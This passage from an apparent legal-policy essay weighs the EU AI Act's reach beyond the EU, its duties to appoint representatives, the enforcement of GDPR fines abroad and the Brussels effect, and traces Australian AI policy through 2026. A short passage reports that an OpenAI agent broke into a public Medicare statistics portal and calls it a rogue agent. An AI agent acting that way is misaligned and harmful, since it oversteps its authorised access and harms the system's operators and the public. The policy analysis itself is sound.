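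Svantesson also objects to the cost of appointing a representative. An Australian company may have to pay a substantial amount, though he gives no figure, while a Swedish competitor needs no representative because it is already in the EU. In 2018 he wondered how a small foreign company would find anyone willing to take on the risk. The same concern applies to the AI Act, because Article 99 allows authorities to fine representatives who neglect their own duties.

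Svantesson wrote that the duty to appoint an EU representative under Article 22(1) is limited to high-risk systems, and he called this limit appropriate. That is correct for Article 22(1), but Article 54 imposes a nearly identical duty on providers of general-purpose models, which his approval of the high-risk limit does not cover. Article 54 took effect on 2 August 2025, more than two years before Article 22 will start to apply. An Australian company therefore already needs a representative before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if nobody uses the model for a high-risk purpose. Open-source models are exempt if they do not pose systemic risk and their developers publish the weights and certain other information.

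The EU has a strong case for these duties. Recital 21 refers to a level playing field and the protection of people's rights. A Swedish provider has an address where authorities can deliver an order, staff they can question and property they can seize. Without a representative, an Australian provider could sell the same product in the same market but be much harder to investigate. The cost Svantesson describes comes from making the Australian provider roughly as reachable as the Swedish one. His own doctrine of market sovereignty supports the EU, since a company that chooses to enter a market should expect to follow its rules.

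The people affected by a system also need someone in the EU to answer for it. A job applicant in Germany does not choose the software that rejects her, and may never learn that it came from Melbourne. In the *University of New South Wales Law Journal*, Toy and Gunasekara (2019) make the related argument that people should be able to complain to their local privacy authority about foreign organisations, because restrictions on exporting data have not protected them well enough. A representative gives the German authority a local contact and access to the documents. If foreign companies had no such duties, providers could avoid scrutiny by moving their offices out of the EU while still selling there.

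Svantesson replied to the level-playing-field argument in his 2018 article on the GDPR. He predicted that other countries would copy the EU, leaving European companies with the cost of complying with foreign laws. He also expected large foreign companies to comply, but many small ones to ignore the law or block European customers. The playing field would then not be level, and authorities would have to choose almost arbitrarily which offenders to pursue.

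His comparison between Sweden and Australia is weaker than his argument about scale, because it leaves out the burden on a Swedish company of being within easy reach of the authorities. If other countries follow the EU's example, a small exporter that might manage one representative could need twenty, and the EU has no good answer to that. An exemption for small or occasional sales would help. Article 27 of the GDPR exempts occasional, low-risk processing, but Article 22 of the AI Act has no equivalent.

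### Enforcing the GDPR abroad

Experience with the GDPR supports Svantesson's doubts about enforcement. The Dutch data protection authority fined Locatefamily.com €525,000 for not appointing a representative in the EU, and then needed advice on how to collect the money. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, commissioned an expert to study the problem. In *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, Kastlová (2024) concluded that such a fine would almost certainly be unenforceable in the United States if the company had no assets in the EU. American courts generally do not enforce foreign penalties, and no treaty requires them to in this field.

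Kastlová concentrates on the United States, but she says a similar rule against enforcing foreign penalties is well established in most countries. EU authorities also need the other state's consent to investigate on its territory. A small Australian company with no European assets may therefore be at little risk of having to pay. This also affects whether such a company faces hyper-regulation, which by Svantesson's definition requires a real risk of enforcement.

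Kastlová considers the GDPR's reach reasonable as policy but doubtful under international law. States usually justify such reach by pointing to a substantial effect on their territory, but the GDPR requires only that a company target people in the EU. The AI Act's output rule is harder to defend on this basis, since its wording requires neither a substantial effect nor targeting. Kastlová also warns that unenforceable provisions may damage the law's credibility.

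A representative solves only part of the problem. Svantesson's 2024 claim that Article 22(1) "ensures enforcement" is too strong. The representative holds documents and deals with the authorities, but nothing in Article 22 makes it pay the provider's fines. The Locatefamily case also shows that a company can ignore the duty to appoint one. Where a representative does make enforcement easier, there is a drawback that Svantesson described in 2022 in connection with online content. An Australian court asked to enforce a foreign state's judgment can refuse because the conduct was lawful in Australia, but it has no chance to do so if the state can get compliance without going to the court.

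Under Article 79 of the AI Act, authorities can also order a non-compliant system that presents a risk off the market, which is close to a market destroying measure. If the Melbourne firm ignored a fine, the German authority could stop the sale of its recruitment software in Germany. The Dutch authorities could put pressure on the bank that buys credit scores from Sydney. The Brisbane company has no European customer, so the authorities would probably be left with a fine they could not collect.

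## Whether Australia should follow the EU, and how EU rules spread

Svantesson writes about cases where EU law itself requires Australians to do something. EU rules can also reach Australia where EU law does not require anyone there to follow them. Companies may apply the rules to everything they sell because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two (the de facto Brussels effect), or the Australian Parliament may copy them (the de jure Brussels effect).

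From December 2027, EU law will require the Melbourne firm that sells CV-screening software to a German employer to document the software and control the quality of its data for that sale. It will require nothing for a sale to an employer in Adelaide. The firm may still give both customers the same software, but it could stop at any time, and a rejected applicant in Adelaide would have no legal complaint if it did, unless Australia passed a similar law.

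### The conditions for a Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term, explains the effect by five conditions. Ben Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, sets them out in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025):

- The EU has a large consumer market.
- It has the expertise and institutions to regulate well.
- It tends to choose strict standards.
- Producers cannot easily move their business away from the EU (inelasticity).
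- Producers cannot easily separate what they supply to the EU from what they supply elsewhere (non-divisibility).

The GDPR is the usual example of how EU rules spread. Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

None of the five conditions requires a law with extraterritorial reach. Even if the EU regulated only products sold on its own territory, a company might find it cheapest to sell the same product everywhere. The EU could therefore drop the output rule and still have a Brussels effect.

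In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied Bradford's conditions to the Act as first proposed. They tentatively concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the Act. They expected the de facto effect mainly for high-risk systems, which they put at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. A developer who wants both a compliant and a non-compliant version may have to change a basic feature early in development and then maintain two sets of technology, so offering the compliant version everywhere can be cheaper.

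They thought this likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but less likely for credit scoring, where markets tend to be regional. So the Melbourne firm would probably build one product, while the Sydney firm could keep a separate credit model for its Dutch bank.

The Brisbane sound maker is a harder case. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that companies would label AI-generated content worldwide, because removing the labels outside the EU could look dishonest. The Brisbane company has a simpler reason. The output rule makes it hard to split its product into EU and non-EU versions, because the company can't tell which of its sounds will end up in a song made in Lisbon. If the marking duty applies, it may have to mark them all.

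### Where these accounts conflict with Svantesson

Siegmann and Anderljung judged the proposal's territorial scope not very broad, and thought a wider scope would make the Brussels effect more likely. Svantesson considers the output rule too broad. The proposal already contained that rule, so later changes to the text don't explain the disagreement. They are probably judging the scope for different purposes. The output rule matters little to whether the Act will change what the world's developers build, since most large developers sell in the EU anyway. Svantesson is concerned with companies that have no real connection to the EU, and the rule can be unjustified even if it applies to only a few of them.

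Siegmann and Anderljung expected multinationals to stay in the EU market and comply, but Svantesson predicted in 2018 that many small foreign companies would ignore EU law or block European customers. Both predictions could come true because they concern companies of different sizes, but an Australian start-up is closer to the companies Svantesson described.

Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued in 2024 that the Act can reduce the global reach of EU policy. In Crum's summary, they say the Act is meant to protect fundamental rights but relies on the more limited model of product safety law, so countries that copied it would copy this weakness too. Almada, writing alone in 2025, also doubted that the Act would transfer well to other countries. Neither view contradicts Svantesson, who objects to whom the Act covers, not to its use of product safety law. But the weakness Almada and Radu describe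 is a reason for Australia to look closely at the Act's contents before copying them. For example, a check before sale can show that recruitment software meets a technical standard, but it does less for an applicant who thinks the software rejected her unfairly.

Crum doubts that the EU will set the world's standard. He prefers Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance. Under this theory, jurisdictions that face the same problem and don't know which rules work best each keep their own approach, watch the others' results and copy selectively. Crum thinks this suits AI because AI's risks are much less certain than those of earlier digital technologies, and because the Act is procedural and leaves a lot open. He notes that the February 2025 Paris AI summit statement echoed many of the Act's concerns without naming it as a major inspiration, and that the United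 States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

Since Crum wrote in August 2025, the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards were not ready. This supports his description of the law as unfinished. It is weaker support for the theory, which also requires the EU to be learning from other countries' results.

### Companies that cite the Act

The most recent evidence comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analysed what almost 3,000 companies worldwide disclose about their use of AI. Nearly half of the companies that cite the Act have their headquarters outside the EU, and more of these are based in the US than in any other country, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article by an outside contributor in The Brussels Times.

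This is good evidence that companies outside Europe are paying attention, but weak evidence of the Brussels effect. A company may cite the Act only because it sells in the EU and has to comply there. The American lead may only reflect how many American companies the Foundation sampled. The article doesn't report that number, how many companies cited the Act, or any figure for Australia.

Citing a law is also different from following it. The article's author concedes that "influence is not the same as impact." A better test would compare what a company gives its customers in different countries. If the Melbourne firm kept the same logs and documents for customers in Adelaide as for those in Germany, with no law requiring it, that would be a de facto Brussels effect.

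### Australian policy since 2024

In 2024 the Australian Government was moving towards the EU's approach. The industry body AMTIL reported in *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* that the government had published a proposals paper with a definition of high-risk AI, ten mandatory guardrails and three options for imposing them. The law firm Lander & Rogers, in *National AI Plan*, describes these proposals as broadly aligned with the EU's approach.

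In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian Government dropped the proposed mandatory guardrails and chose not to introduce a standalone AI Act, as MinterEllison explained in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. In the chapter *Keep Australians safe*, the government said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Each regulator would handle AI harms in its own field, and a new AI Safety Institute would test systems and share what it learned.

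Seven months later, on 15 July 2026, the government changed course again. It announced a set of Australian Standards for AI and created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. In *AI in Australia's interests*, it said it expected to legislate the standards early in 2027. Much of the announcement concerned data centres, which would have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently. The government also said that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. In *Australian AI Update*, the law firm White & Case called the announcement a reversal of the earlier policy, because it replaced voluntary standards with mandatory ones written for AI.

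A consultation paper followed in September, covering data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training the most advanced ("frontier") models, according to Neely (2026) in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*.

That month the government also learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a public Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. In October a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models before companies could train them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

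On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator to enforce the standards, which would cover all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia (Associated Press, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal*, 2026). Companies would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks and quickly report incidents such as a model acting against its developer's intentions. The government has not yet set the penalties.

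The same parliamentary committee published its final report later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business, in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee wants Australia neither to simply follow bigger AI players nor to stay uninvolved. The recommendations, none of which is law yet, include a safety regulator and payment for creators whose work trains AI models.

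In early December 2026, Australia has no general AI law, and its frontier standards are still proposals. Under a smaller rule that starts on 10 December, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Neely points out that having a person review the output does not avoid this duty. The Melbourne firm's Australian customers may therefore have to disclose that they use software to screen applicants.

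The Australian standards of July 2026 concern data centres and frontier developers, and do not revive the 2024 guardrails. Most of the EU's Act instead regulates what people use AI for, such as recruitment or lending. The new Australian standards would place no duties on a small company selling recruitment software. Their nearest EU equivalents are the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which also include security and incident reporting.

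Australia is also claiming jurisdiction, through standards for companies that want to operate there. This approach resembles the market-based tests Svantesson favours, but the OpenAI breach shows a gap in such tests. The standards would cover OpenAI because it does business in Australia. If a developer with no Australian customers lost control of an agent and the agent broke into the same portal, the standards as announced might not apply, even though the harm would be the same. The EU's output rule has the opposite fault of applying too broadly.

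### The case for each choice

In November 2024, the Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence called for a dedicated, economy-wide law to regulate high-risk uses of AI, with a list of those uses that lawmakers could extend, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. The main attraction of an Australian AI Act is that a company could look in one place to see whether it had duties, whereas now it has to check privacy, consumer, copyright, workplace and online safety law. Neely also warns that when obligations are separate, each looks narrow and none ever feels urgent.

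However, the committee departed from the EU's law by proposing that the high-risk list include general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The EU has separate rules for these models, and only the most powerful ones have to meet its extra safety duties. Australia's rules could therefore have been stricter than the EU's for an ordinary language model.

Siegmann and Anderljung give the best reasons for making rules compatible with the EU's without necessarily copying them. Requirements that conflict with the Act's would make trade harder, and companies that already comply with EU law would find similar rules at home easier to follow. Compatible rules would let the Melbourne firm prepare one set of documents for both markets. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) add that Australia has limited regulatory clout and that innovation depends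 on predictable rules. If Australia demanded something unusual, a large developer might leave the Australian market rather than change its product.

Compatibility with EU rules also has drawbacks. A Perth company with only Australian customers would have to pay for compliance from scratch and would save nothing in return. Parliament would also be aligning Australian law with duties for high-risk AI systems that do not yet apply and that the EU has already postponed once.

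Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School supports relying on existing law and searching systematically for gaps, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Her approach avoids adding a second set of rules where one already works. Discrimination law, for example, can apply to an employer that discriminates against women whether or not it used AI to do so. McGrath and Reynolds, the opposition senators on the Senate committee, wanted a framework that protected security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without limiting AI's opportunities, according to their *Dissenting report*.

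Critics of the December 2025 plan replied that existing law was inadequate for problems specific to AI, including those raised by AI agents. The OpenAI breach supports their point. The Associated Press reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, and the government has agreed to consider changing the criminal law. But the breach involved a rogue agent in a Medicare portal, so it is weak evidence about whether existing law can deal with recruitment software or credit scoring. For those uses, Selvadurai's search for gaps looks like the sensible first step, provided Parliament then fills them. The argument for compatibility with EU rules is stronger for frontier models, where Australia has already decided to legislate and the EU has rules in force.

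Svantesson does not appear to have made a recommendation on whether Australia should follow the EU. His criticisms of the Act don't settle the question, because they mostly concern its reach and the duty to appoint a representative. Australia's Parliament could adopt the EU's duties for high-risk systems without adopting either.

### What jurisdictional interoperability would ask of Australia

Svantesson has a general goal for countries whose laws overlap, which he calls "jurisdictional interoperability". In his 2018 article on hyper-regulation, he defined it as a situation with very few serious clashes between legal systems and an acceptable level of lesser ones. Two laws clash, in his account, when they impose conflicting duties or when one gives a person a right that conflicts with a duty under the other.

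He chose this goal after rejecting more ambitious ones. Making all countries' laws the same would be best, but he considers it entirely unrealistic. Following the strictest law everywhere would make the internet much less useful, and dividing it into national networks would end the internet as it exists now. He expects progress through many thousands of small steps, and thinks everyone from legislators and courts to law students can help find and remove inconsistencies. This is close to Crum's experimentalist picture, except that Svantesson is interested in whether people can obey every country's rules at once rather than in how countries learn which rules work.

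He has not applied the goal to Australia's AI rules, so the suggestions below are inferences from his definition.

Copying EU law does not necessarily prevent clashes. If Australia copied the EU's duty to appoint a representative, a Canadian developer covered by both laws would need two representatives instead of one, even though the laws matched. Australia could let foreign developers name a single contact for several regulators, or exempt those with few Australian customers.

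**The frontier standards need a clear test for when they apply.** "Operate in Australia" could mean selling there, training models there or merely having a website that Australians can visit. Under Svantesson's layered approach, Parliament could set different thresholds for different duties. For example, the duty to report an attack on an Australian system could apply to any developer responsible for it, while routine paperwork could apply only to companies that sell in Australia.

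**Parliament should provide a way to resolve serious conflicts between Australian and foreign law.** Suppose Australia required a developer to give Australia's security agencies early access to a model, but another country's export law prohibited that. A procedure for reviewing such conflicts, like the one Svantesson praised in the EU's proposed rules on electronic evidence, would let an Australian court weigh the two countries' interests before imposing a penalty.

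**Regulators should share forms and definitions where they can.** The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a set amount of training computation, while the Australian definition of frontier AI, as the Associated Press reports it, refers to the most advanced models at the time. A developer could be covered in one jurisdiction and unsure whether it is covered in the other. This clash is less serious because the developer can comply with both laws by assuming that both apply, but doing so takes time and adds legal fees. The Australian regulator could reduce the extra work by accepting an incident report written for the EU's AI Office if it contained the facts an Australian report would need.

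Copyright is a harder case. If Australia gives artists control over AI training, a developer may have a duty in Australia that conflicts with a right to use the same works under another country's law. The developer can comply with both laws by buying licences, so this too may be a lesser clash. But Svantesson does not say how many lesser clashes are acceptable or how to weigh them against the value of the protection. A developer could cite his goal as a reason for Australia to relax its copyright rule, and an Australian novelist could reply that the clash is worth accepting.
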